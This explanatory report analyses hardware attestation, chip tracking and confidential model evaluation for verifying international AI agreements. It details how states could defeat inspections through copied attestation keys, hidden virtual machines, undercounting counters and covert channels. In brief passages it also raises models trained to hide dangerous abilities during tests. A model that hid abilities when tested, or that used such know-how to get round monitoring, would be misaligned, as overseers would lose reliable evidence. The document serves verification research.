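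Asking for more reports doesn't help either. If a vendor that cooperates once does so every time, a violator would produce ten valid reports in a row about 90 percent of the time. A compliant state would do so about 90.4 percent of the time, assuming its honest faults are independent. After ten valid reports, the chance of a violation would be 19.9 percent, slightly higher than after one, because a compliant state has more chances for an honest fault over ten reports, while the vendor's help keeps a violator's reports valid.

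The same kind of report can achieve the 2.4 percent result when its vendor is outside the inspected state's reach, as might be the case for an AMD report from a Chinese data centre or a Hygon report from Virginia. The figure rises to 7.8 percent because of custody. The vendor is still just as unlikely to help, but an operator that has sole custody of the machine and a government laboratory's support succeeds more often without the vendor's help.

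The higher value of f may be more accurate for current hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attesting AI workloads to the standard that governance would need still requires research and development. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies.

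How low c has to be depends on how much doubt the inspectors can accept. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent confidence as a level that an inspecting state might find sufficient. To reach it with f at 0.05, the inspectors would have to believe that the chance of the vendor cooperating was below about 41 percent. If custody were poorer and f were 0.3, that limit would fall to 20 percent.

An invalid report is stronger evidence than a valid one. Even when c is 0.9, it would raise the chance of a violation from 20 to about 70 percent, because honest faults are rare and a state that could have had a valid report failed to produce one. With c and f both at 0.05, the figure would be about 96 percent. Inspectors therefore have some reason to collect reports from the inspected state's vendor, as long as they treat a valid one as close to no evidence. They would probably catch few violations this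 way, since a violator with that vendor's help would produce an invalid report less than 10 percent of the time.

Inspectors would have to estimate these quantities, and some are much easier to estimate than others. The 99 percent corresponds to what Brotz calls sensitivity, the share of true matches that a method correctly accepts, and engineers can measure it on honest machines. They can get some idea of f by paying skilled attackers to try. Nobody can measure c in a laboratory, because it depends on what executives would do under pressure from their government. It is the chance that the vendor would help a state that had already decided to cheat, and a state with that much at stake would press harder than usual. Kouzes and colleagues have inspectors begin by asking how the inspected state might deceive the equipment, how likely it is to use each method, and what consequences it would face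 if caught. They note that the answers are generally sensitive, so the two sides are unlikely to compare figures.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to ask whether a vendor is "trusted" without saying by whom and for what. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, recalls that a trusted component in computing originally meant one that can hurt you if it fails, while a trustworthy component came with evidence that it wouldn't. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, gives the example of a US National Security Agency employee who is caught selling keys to a Chinese diplomat. The agency trusted the employee, who was not trustworthy. An industry glossary that Gollmann quotes defines a "root of trust" as a component that must behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour, so the term describes a risk. "American inspectors rely on Hygon to refuse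 a request from Beijing" makes the problem clearer than "Hygon is trusted".

Another mistake is to turn the rule into a list of acceptable vendor nationalities. An American negotiator who insisted on excluding Chinese chips from the whole agreement would exclude them even where a Chinese model owner needs protection from an American host. China might then refuse to send the model.

People from commercial security may also assume that they can rely on every party but one, since they usually protect a customer against one dishonest party at a time. That assumption fails between states. Baker and colleagues consider a case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all work together against the inspectors because their government has organised it. Several of the security specialists they interviewed said this differed from the threats they normally study.

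Handing some of a vendor's authority to the inspectors is also only a partial remedy. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that inspectors could take over the authority to approve a chip's system software and revoke the vendor's old approval key. This would stop the vendor from signing malicious firmware in future, but it would not remove a malicious circuit already in the silicon or erase a copy of the attestation key that the vendor had kept.

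Finally, negotiators may use "authentication" for two assurances. Kouzes and colleagues point out that in American usage it means making sure that equipment gives correct results, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities, uses it for checking that data is valid. A correct signature from a Hygon chip can show that nobody altered the report on its way to the inspectors, but an official who hears that the report has been "authenticated" might conclude that it is also accurate.

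## Checking the inspected state's own computing

A limit on AI development is hard to enforce without evidence about the computing each state does on its own territory. Baker and colleagues divide the work of getting this evidence into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the computing a state declared took place as described, and that the state did no other large-scale computing, whether or not they know about the chips used. Export controls add the related task of establishing where particular chips are.

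In each of these tasks the inspected state gains from a false report, so verifiers cannot rely on attestation from its own vendor, whether that is Hygon in China or AMD in Virginia. A vendor from outside the inspected state would remove that objection, but several gaps would remain even if the vendor were honest.

| Task | What a report would claim | How a cooperative vendor falsifies it | What an honest vendor's report leaves open |
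|---|---|---|---|
| A declared run happened as stated | This code and data produced this model | It signs for a run that never took place | Whether the hashes cover everything that matters |
| Declared chips did nothing else | This chip ran these jobs and no others | It signs system software that omits some jobs | Current reports cover one virtual machine, not the whole chip |
| No chips are hidden | Nothing, since a hidden chip sends no report | It leaves chips out of its production records | Almost everything |
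| Chips are where the state says | This chip answered from within a certain distance | It gives the chip's key to a computer at the declared site | What the chip is doing, and for whom |

A state that means to cheat will do so in the way inspectors are least likely to detect. Baker and colleagues conclude that a set of checks is only about as good as its weakest check. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a false training record but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful violator would build the data centre, and the chance of catching it would be 20 percent.

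### Whether a declared run took place as stated

A workload certificate is a chip's signed statement of how it produced a result. One certificate might link a trained model to the exact code and data behind it, and another might link a piece of generated text to the model and prompt that produced it. According to Baker and colleagues, developers have already released a limited version as open-source software. For one stretch of a training run, the certificate could take the form

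certificate = Sign(H(code), H(data), H(weights before), H(weights after))

where H is a hash function and Sign uses the chip's attestation key. The weights at the end of one stretch should match the weights at the start of the next, so a missing stretch would show up as a break in the chain. The inspectors would see only hashes, and the model itself would stay secret.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model on biological data that the agreement prohibits. If Hygon, the chip's vendor, has kept a copy of the chip's key, it can sign a certificate that names a harmless dataset instead, and the signature will be valid. But Hygon can't change what training on that dataset would produce. The certificate commits the laboratory to particular starting weights, a dataset and resulting weights, and inspectors can pick a stretch of the training at random, demand the underlying files and run it again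 on machines they trust. If the harmless data doesn't lead from the weights at the start of that stretch to roughly those at the end, the certificate is false.

The inspectors can re-run a random sample of stretches instead of the whole run, just as they can use random sampling to look for altered chips. If 5 percent of the stretches were false, re-running 60 chosen at random would give about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false stretch. Recognising it is harder, because results vary slightly between machines and the inspectors have to allow some tolerance. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might be able to construct files that pass the comparison without doing the computation. Catching such files requires further tests, which researchers are still developing.

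Other weaknesses would remain whichever vendor made the chip. Gloria Z points out that a badly designed hashing scheme could give two models with very different properties the same hash, without anyone breaking the hash function. This could happen if the designers left the order of the values vague to hide the model's architecture, or if the scheme took the hash too early while the model was loading. Software can also disguise weights and data so that the chip fails to recognise them, a problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved. Even an accurate certificate may describe a run that breaks the rules, so somebody still has to evaluate the model and its data.

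### Whether the declared chips did anything else

Even flawless attestation reports cover only the work that someone chose to attest. Gloria Z imagines a company that declares a data centre with 10,000 accelerators and says they run only a particular set of models. Inspectors ask for attestation reports from every deployment, and every report is in order. Meanwhile, the hypervisor starts another virtual machine that runs a different model without monitoring. Enclaves are isolated from each other by design, so the compliant enclave can't detect the other virtual machine.

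If each accelerator performs 10^15 operations a second and the company diverts a fraction f of the centre's capacity, the time it needs to reach 10^24 operations is

t = 10^24 / (f × 10^4 × 10^15) = 10^5 / f seconds

With f at 1 percent, the hidden run would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. Gloria Z gives a figure of about 100 days and describes the estimate as very rough. The 10^24 figure is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose fellowship supported the post. The estimate assumes that the accelerators run at full speed. Training runs often achieve less than half of a chip's peak, and at 40 percent the hidden run would take about 290 days. Newer accelerators are several times faster, which would shorten the run.

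In this example, the vendor is honest, the chips are genuine and every report is true. But the reports cover only deployments, while the agreement limits everything the chips do, so replacing Hygon with AMD in China, or AMD with Hygon in Virginia, would make no difference.

Baker and colleagues outline a potential design for closing the gap, which they say still needs research. It uses secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. If nobody could switch secure boot off, the approved software could issue a certificate for every job, and the operator could neither delete a certificate nor avoid creating one. The choice of vendor would then matter again, because the vendor normally approves the system software. Hygon could sign a version that skips one military customer's jobs, and the remaining certificates would look like a complete set.

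Counting operations inside the chip has a similar weakness. Many processors already have performance counters for tuning software, and inspectors could compare the counts with the declared work. But a vendor cooperating with the inspected state could make the counters undercount. Even with an honest vendor, the state would have reason to object, because the counters can leak secrets. Gloria Z cites attacks called CounterSEVeillance that used such counters to extract secrets from enclaves.

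Gloria Z also suggests a check that needs no signature from the vendor. Inspectors could have an accelerator run a quick calculation on the model that is supposed to be in its memory. If the chip had to fetch the model from elsewhere, its answer would arrive too late. Inspectors would have to challenge many chips at once, because otherwise the operator could forward the challenge to an accelerator that held the model. A vendor could still help the operator cheat by building a chip with more memory than its specification lists, but that requires special hardware and is much harder to conceal than a copied key.

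### Whether some chips are hidden

Attestation helps least when the state keeps an undeclared data centre. The chips there can produce valid reports, but nobody sends them to the inspectors. The inspectors can't tell from the declared centre's 10,000 reports that another centre exists.

The vendor's sales and production records might help inspectors count the state's chips. A vendor from the inspected state can leave a batch out of its records, whereas a foreign vendor's records provide a count that the inspected state doesn't control. Even those records become less useful once the chips change hands. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. NVIDIA, an American vendor,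 had every reason to answer the committee truthfully, but it could not account for all its chips.

Vendors could also make chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission, which would soon make a hidden data centre useless. Baker and colleagues call this compliance-locking. A Chinese vendor could defeat it by making some chips without the lock. A lock on an American chip would be more convincing to American inspectors, but it might let Washington shut down Chinese data centres for reasons unrelated to the agreement. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest having a known set of the inspected state's own chips issue the permissions while inspectors watch the traffic to and from them. The inspectors would then learn which chips were active without being able to shut them down.

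The more direct approach is to follow the chips themselves. Inspectors could check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from the factory until their destruction, using cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. Chips bought before the agreement would be the hardest to trace. To search for hidden sites, inspectors could use satellite images and suppliers' records, and could visit data centres during construction to look for concealed rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Baker and colleagues regard these searches as supplements because a determined state could evade each of them. It could put a data centre underwater, for example, though it would then need one of the few contractors experienced in such work, and the contractor's employees might talk.

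### Evidence from outside the chip

Since the inspected state's vendor can falsify what its chips report, Baker and colleagues look for evidence from outside the chips. One source is a network tap, which copies a random sample of the data passing between servers, racks or individual chips. Inspectors can compare the sample with the traffic that the declared work should generate. Both states would need to vet the taps. Taps between racks would miss the traffic inside each rack, but tapping every link between accelerators would require redesigning some of the most advanced and secret hardware in the data centre.

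Taps also conflict with confidential computing. Inspectors can use tapped traffic only if it is unencrypted or their analysis machines have the key, but the confidential modes of current chips encrypt data between the processor and the accelerator. A state that turned on every protection so that it could offer attestation reports might therefore make its traffic harder to check with taps.

Power meters and other analog sensors avoid this problem because they measure the chip's physical behaviour. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for three signs of undeclared work: declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that use more electricity than those jobs need, and a detailed pattern of power use that doesn't fit the jobs. To interpret the readings, inspectors need to know how efficiently a given job can run on a given chip, because a state could exaggerate the resources its declared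 jobs need and use the difference for something else.

Re-running sampled work limits this kind of padding because an exaggerated job would finish too quickly. Inspectors would re-run the work on a small "trusted cluster" of computers that they supplied and guarded, while the inspected state controlled what information left the building. Re-running also complements sensors. It can show that a record is false but can't find unrecorded work, while sensors can detect that something else is running but not what it is. A violator that omits a job leaves unexplained electricity use, and if it invents another job to explain the electricity, inspectors can sample that false record.

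Even a trusted cluster can depend on the inspected state's chip vendor. To repeat work from a Hygon accelerator exactly, American inspectors might want Hygon accelerators of their own, and those could contain a function that makes false results appear correct. Baker and colleagues propose converting the code to run on the inspectors' hardware, comparing the results, and checking the Hygon chip's speed and power use against a model of its design. The inspectors could also use trusted processors and network equipment around the suspect accelerators. Simulating the accelerators in software would be safer still, but one specialist Baker's team interviewed estimated an overhead of around 10,000 times, so it would work only for tiny samples.

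Personnel-based checks depend even less on hardware. Inspectors could meet employees regularly, let them privately see some of their employer's declarations and reward those who report false ones. They could also interview staff to look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies can search for violations without the inspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the quickest to introduce, but are unsure how well they would work against a small group of carefully vetted people. They expect that states could get around both on-chip checks and external devices until much more research is done.

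Whether external evidence is enough may depend on how much precision the agreement requires. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. The hidden run in Gloria Z's example needs the equivalent of 100 chips. If the inspectors' accounting were accurate only to within 5 percent, the operator could divert the capacity of 500 chips and reach 10^24 operations in about 23 days. To keep the hidden total below that threshold for a year, inspectors would have to detect a diversion of about 0.3 percent. A larger data centre would require greater precision.

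Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give the smallest margins of error, because external devices can only measure a chip's activity indirectly. Negotiators would then have to choose between more precise evidence from chips whose vendor the inspected state can direct and evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor but may be too coarse for a strict limit. A treaty that relied on external evidence would probably need a higher threshold than MIRI's, or fewer and smaller data centres.

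### What a suspect report is still worth

American inspectors would still gain something from Hygon's reports, because falsifying them would require the state to involve more people in the deception. A specialist with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that altering a chip's design normally leaves a paper trail, needs several layers of approval and becomes known to many people in the company. But signing reports with a copied key might need only a few employees with access to the key store and someone at the data centre.

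As an illustration, if each accomplice had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the violation, the chance of exposure with n accomplices would be 1 − 0.99^n. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 85 core contributors, and a secret project of that size would face a 57 percent chance of exposure. Adding five people to forge reports would raise it to 60 percent, while adding 50 to alter a chip would raise it to 74 percent. A state would presumably choose to forge reports. It would also select people who were unlikely to talk, and Baker and colleagues expect that automating AI research could reduce the number of people it needs.

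Reports also fix the state's account of events. Once the laboratory has handed over hashes of its code, data and weights, it can't change its account undetected after learning which part the inspectors intend to check. Gloria Z describes a scheme in which the operator commits to a stream of records with a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one so that the operator can later prove that a given record was included. Employees who have seen the real work can compare it with the committed records.

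This benefit is considerable, but little of it comes from Hygon, because the laboratory could commit to the same hashes by sending them to the inspectors from an ordinary computer. Hygon's signature adds a claim about which chip did the work, and the inspectors can't rely on that claim. They should therefore insist on the commitments even if they reject Hygon's attestation entirely.

The reports would be most useful for catching carelessness. An operator might load an unapproved version of a model or forget to start the monitoring software. If nobody has arranged a cover-up with the vendor, an ordinary Hygon chip will report a measurement that doesn't match the approved one. The same may happen when a company breaks the rules without its government's knowledge. Inspectors would learn about everyday compliance, but they would tend to find the least deliberate violations.

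Inspectors can therefore use the reports to decide which sites to visit. A missing report, a break in a chain of certificates or a mismatch with a power reading is a good reason for a visit. Even a complete set of valid reports does not justify installing fewer sensors, re-running fewer jobs or cancelling a visit. Chinese inspectors should treat AMD's and NVIDIA's reports from American data centres in the same way.

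### Where the chips are

Location is the task for which governments are closest to using such reports, and here the exporting state often holds the root of trust. In ping-based verification, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a nonce. The chip signs it and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can be at most

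d = 200 × t / 2 kilometres

away. A reply to a landmark in Singapore after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres. From Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. Congestion can make a nearby chip seem distant, but nothing can make a distant chip seem near as long as only that chip can sign the reply.

That condition depends on the vendor. Suppose China declares that some Hygon accelerators are in a civilian data centre in Guizhou, then moves them to a secret site. If Hygon supplies copies of the accelerators' keys, an ordinary computer in Guizhou can answer every ping on time, and inspectors would discover the move only by visiting the data centre. With NVIDIA accelerators, the operator would have to extract the keys from the chips, because China can't direct NVIDIA to provide them. Forwarding the pings from Guizhou to the secret site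 instead would add a delay that inspectors could detect.

An exporter's root is therefore far more useful to the exporting state than a root held by the state under inspection. The same would be true for Beijing if it sold Huawei accelerators abroad and wanted to know whether they had ended up in an American military laboratory. But many Chinese data centres contain American chips, while few if any American data centres contain Chinese ones. Washington would therefore learn much more than Beijing from a treaty that relied on exporters' roots.

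Even the right vendor may have a conflict of interest, because it earns money from chips that reach smugglers through an apparently legitimate buyer. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a trusted third party run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results. The report proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, certify this party. This would suit American export enforcement, but Chinese officials would hardly regard the certified party as neutral in a treaty.

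CSET concludes that pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the strongest feasible method, although it warns that location checks have significant shortcomings. A ping can't show what a chip is computing or who is using it, no matter who runs the system. For example, a Chinese company can rent accelerators in Southeast Asia over the internet, and pings will correctly locate the chips there.

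American law is moving towards such checks. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export. The mechanism could use software, firmware or hardware, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would also qualify. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, so a smuggler could move equipment before the auditors arrived.

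The bill may not produce attestation reports. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists facility inspections, "company attestations" and pings among the options. A company attestation appears to be a firm's own statement, which needs no signature from a chip. The article relays an *MIT Technology Review* interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor. Foster said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the bill's tracking measures, but never put it in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

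*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the bill was one of three export-control measures that senators planned to add to the annual defence bill. China's embassy in Washington objected. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott's approval as the last one needed and says the defence package could appear within days. The measures were not yet law as of December 4.

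NVIDIA has introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the export-control agency. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators and that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use it. Customers who obtained chips without NVIDIA's knowledge most need watching, but requiring known customers to use the tool can help find them only indirectly, when a registered chip stops reporting.

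China reacted to the idea of tracking before most of these steps. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and to claims that technology for locating NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, added in a post on August 5 that the chips did not have and should not have "kill switches", because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

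NVIDIA could offer a tool that reports a chip's location and still truthfully deny that the chip has a hidden function that turns it off. But the regulator can't confirm that denial by examining an H20, for the same reasons that American inspectors can't clear a Hygon chip. NVIDIA's location reports are useful to Washington because the company is independent of Beijing, but that independence also gives Beijing grounds to fear what else the chip might do.

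That fear could leave fewer chips in China whose reports American inspectors can use, because it gives Chinese officials a reason to steer data centres towards domestic accelerators. One measure in the American defence package would add to this effect by blocking sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If both policies work, a growing share of China's computing will depend on Huawei's and Hygon's keys.

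## Evaluating a model on a rival's premises

Huawei's and Hygon's keys are of little use to American inspectors in a Chinese data centre, but they would help if a Chinese developer had to let Americans test its model. Suppose an agreement lets each state test the other's most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A Chinese laboratory has to send its new model to a US government test facility in Virginia. The laboratory insists that the model run only on Huawei's Ascend accelerators and ships a rack of them to the site.

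The laboratory has to protect its model's weights, since anyone who obtains them can run the model. The testers' questions also have to stay secret, or the test stops working. *Double Blind Evals* cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models examined. Companies mostly worry that a leak will inflate a score, but under a treaty, a laboratory that knew the questions could train its model to fail only those while keeping the dangerous ability.

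### From encrypted weights to a short result

Before anything moves, the two sides agree on the software that will load the model, put the questions to it and write the result. Each side compiles the source code and confirms that it gets the same hash. If one side wants to hide part of its code, *Double Blind Evals* suggests letting it black out those parts, provided the enclave ensures that they call only functions on an approved list. Functions that add or multiply matrices could be on the list because they can't send data anywhere. The test then runs as follows:

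1. The laboratory encrypts the weights with a key that it keeps in China, and sends the encrypted files to Virginia. The Americans can copy the files but can't read them.
2. An accelerator starts up, measures the agreed software and generates a new pair of keys. It signs a report that contains the measurement, the laboratory's nonce and the new public key.
3. The laboratory checks the report in China against its own copy of Huawei's root certificate.
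4. If the report passes, the laboratory encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report and sends it to Virginia. Only the enclave that made the report can decrypt it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights, the testers load their questions, and the model answers.
6. The software writes a result in the agreed format, such as the number of dangerous tasks that the model completed.
7. The enclave erases its memory and shuts down.

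The check and the delivery of the key together make up conditional key release. The laboratory's rule could be

release the key only if (the signature chains to Huawei's root) and (the nonce is the one just sent) and (the measurement matches the agreed software) and (the firmware is recent) and (the chip is one the laboratory shipped)

A computer should apply this rule without exceptions, because the laboratory can't take back a key after sending it. Commercial services can be less strict. Alibaba Cloud's instructions for one of its confidential servers allow a service to continue after a failed attestation, with a warning about the risk.

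In the Virginia test, the laboratory would need to run the service that holds the key, because an American-run service could release the key without checking the enclave's attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running AI models inside enclaves, describes a key-management service that decrypts data only for an enclave whose attestation it has verified. In Huawei's cloud, according to the company's security white paper (2025), the enclave sends its attestation document and the encrypted data to the key service, which checks the document, decrypts the data and encrypts it again for that enclave alone.

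The agreed format limits how much information the result can carry. If the model has 500 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, its weights take up 4 × 10^12 bits. A test that returns a thousand pass-or-fail marks gives out 1,000 bits, so software that secretly hid weights in the marks would need four billion tests to get them all out. A thousand full written answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about 17 bits per token, could hold 17 million bits, which would cut the number of tests to about 235,000. Written answers also let the testers train another model to imitate this one, so the laboratory would want to limit the number of questions.

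Erasing the enclave's memory doesn't remove the encrypted files, and the Americans may have kept copies. The laboratory therefore has to protect its key for as long as the model is worth stealing, or destroy the key after the test. It should also use a new key for every model, so that a leaked key exposes only one set of weights.

### Who benefits from each guarantee

A confidential evaluation offers three guarantees, and they protect different parties. Applying the test for choosing a vendor to each one gives different answers:

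| Guarantee | Who relies on it | Who gains if it fails | Can Huawei's root support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay secret | The Chinese laboratory | The United States | Yes |
| The questions stay secret | The American testers | China | No |
| The result is true | The American testers | China | No |

Huawei's root of trust can help keep the weights secret because the laboratory fears that the United States will copy them, and Washington can't direct Huawei. China can direct the company, but it would gain nothing by helping Americans copy a Chinese model.

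The testers should give the same report almost no weight. An Ascend chip could contain a hidden function that stores their questions, or one that detects a test and substitutes harmless answers, and Huawei could still sign a valid report. The testers can let the laboratory have its report as long as they treat the rack as a hostile device inside their building and protect their own interests in other ways.

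### How the testers can protect themselves

The testers' main advantage is that they control the building and can cut the rack off from every network. A chip that has stored their questions would still need another way to send them to China.

The testers can't unplug the connection until the laboratory has received the attestation report and sent its key. Until then, a dishonest chip could hide data in what it sends. A new public key looks random, and many kinds of signature contain a random number, so the chip could choose these values to encode a message. The testers should therefore finish attestation and key release, and unplug the connection, before the questions enter the room. After that, only the agreed result goes to China, and the testers can read it first.

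A second test on the same rack would bring the problem back, because the accelerators would have to produce new reports, which could contain questions stored during the first test. The testers could ask for new accelerators, finish all their tests in one session, or accept that China may have seen the old questions.

China also can't simply take the rack back afterwards, because the Americans would worry that it had stored their questions. China would not want to leave it in Virginia either, in case it held traces of the weights. The simplest solution is to destroy the accelerators while both sides watch. This would make each test expensive, although the hardware would probably cost much less than the model.

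Isolation keeps the questions from leaking but doesn't ensure that the result is correct. The result could be wrong if the laboratory sent a weaker model, the accelerators changed the model's answers, or the software miscalculated the score. To guard against incorrect scoring, the testers can score the answers on an American computer in the same isolated room and let only the score leave. To help inspectors detect a substituted model, the laboratory can commit to a hash of the weights before the test, which inspectors can later compare with the models that China deploys. No vendor's chip can detect whether a developer trained a model to hide an ability.

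To catch altered answers, the testers need to repeat part of the test on accelerators they trust. They would choose the questions at random after the first run, so that the Ascend chips couldn't be programmed to leave those particular answers unaltered. If the chips had altered 100 of 1,000 answers, a random 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them.

The two kinds of accelerator round numbers differently, so the same model may word its answers differently on each. The American machine could instead read the recorded answer and calculate how likely the model was to choose each word. A genuine answer should consist mostly of likely words. If the Ascend chips had replaced a detailed recipe with a refusal, some of the refusal's words would usually be very unlikely under the real model.

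The repeat run is a problem for the laboratory because its weights have to run on chips from a vendor that the US government can direct. An arrangement like Baker and colleagues' trusted cluster could be a compromise. Chinese staff could watch the American machine throughout the repeat run, block every connection out of the room and see the machine destroyed afterwards.

Even if the laboratory accepts this for the repeat run, Ascend accelerators may still be useful for the main test, because guards can watch one machine closely for an hour more reliably than they can watch a rack for weeks. A full evaluation may take weeks, especially if the model has to carry out long tasks, whereas 30 questions may take less than an hour.

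China might still refuse a repeat run of the secret model. The testers could then run a public model on both kinds of accelerator and compare the answers. This would show whether the Ascend chips normally compute correctly, but the chips could still compute incorrectly when running the secret model. Without the repeat run, the testers would have little protection against a false result.

### What Chinese accelerators can do

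In 2024, Huawei's Zurich research centre and the Swiss university ETH Zurich designed Ascend-CC, a system that would suit the laboratory well. *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, describes a later version that they built by modifying the software of an Ascend 910A accelerator.

In Huawei's design, only the accelerator has to be trustworthy, because the server handles only encrypted files. NVIDIA's confidential mode also needs an enclave on the server's main processor. With Huawei's design, the Americans could therefore install the Ascend accelerators in their own servers without exposing the weights, and would have less Chinese hardware to isolate.

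The server copies the encrypted model into the accelerator's memory. The accelerator then removes the server's access to that memory and won't decrypt anything until its firmware confirms that the access is gone. It also checks the server's scheduled operations against a signed record of what the model should run. Without this check, the server could add an instruction to copy out the weights. Once the model has answered, the accelerator encrypts the answer, wipes the input and restores the server's access to that part of the memory.

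The laboratory that owns the model and the testers who own the questions use separate keys, which are meant to protect each side's secrets from the other. Between rivals, the design would protect only the laboratory, because the testers would be relying on Huawei's chip to keep their questions secret.

The protection adds little time. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, it increased inference time by 0.91 percent for GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, and by 0.028 percent for Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B, which is about 64 times larger. The extra work grows more slowly than the model's own computing, so the percentage slowdown is largest for small models and short inputs. With 50 tokens, GPT-Neo took 16 percent longer.

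These figures come from models that fit on one accelerator. The 910A has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the laboratory's 500-billion-parameter model would need at least 16 of them to hold its weights. Dhar and colleagues do not protect a model split across several accelerators. Their accelerators can exchange about 60 gigabytes a second, but the processor cores on the chip can encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes a second. Encrypting all the traffic between chips would slow the links roughly tenfold, and Dhar and colleagues conclude that this encryption would need dedicated hardware.

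Dhar and colleagues also exclude side channels, which are indirect clues to a secret, such as how much power a chip uses or how long a step takes. This is a serious omission for a test in Virginia, where the Americans supply the electricity and could record the rack's power use for weeks. They exclude attempts to copy a model by asking it many questions too, although they note that the owner can make the model stop answering after a set number.

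Huawei has since described similar features in its own Ascend accelerators. According to its September 2025 white paper, they can block the server from their memory, sign reports on their software and clear the memory before another user's task begins. Another feature keeps the weights scrambled during the computation and ties them to a particular accelerator, which Huawei says slows the model by around 5 percent. The paper opens with a notice that customers may not get every feature it describes, so the laboratory would need to establish which ones its own rack supports.

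For models that need many chips, Huawei proposes xEnclave, which would join an enclave on the main processor to several accelerators. It would divide the root of trust among several components so that a fault in one wouldn't compromise the whole cluster. This could reassure the Chinese laboratory, but American testers would gain nothing from it if Huawei made all the components.

Huawei also has a method for attaching accelerators that lack confidential-computing features to an enclave on its Kunpeng server processors. Kunpeng's *What's New* page lists a guide, added in March 2026, to using graphics processors with such enclaves. The method is convenient because it works with existing hardware. But if an accelerator can't attest to its own software, the laboratory has no signed evidence about the chip that will hold its decrypted weights.

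The DIGITIMES article *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* reports the commercial launch of a newer Ascend processor for running models, so the speeds measured on the 910A are a poor guide to what a current rack would achieve.

### Pilots between friendly parties

Nobody has publicly tried a confidential evaluation between rival states, but companies and friendly governments have tested the basic procedure. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, ran a small pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot.

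Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of secret questions. A researcher wrote the test using fake versions of both. After the two organisations approved the code, they sent the model and the data through encrypted connections to an enclave with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 accelerator in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave ran the test, returned the result and shut down.

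Creating, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Trask and colleagues therefore regard the process of reaching agreement as the main thing to improve. Two rival governments would presumably take far longer to approve each other's code.

Anthropic and the institute both relied on AMD and NVIDIA as chip vendors, and on Microsoft and NVIDIA to check the attestation reports. (Trask and colleagues call these checking services "relying parties", but Birkholz and colleagues would call them verifiers.) Relying on these vendors was reasonable because neither side had much reason to fear that AMD or NVIDIA would help the other side cheat. A Chinese institute testing a secret American model would have had good reason to object to both vendors.

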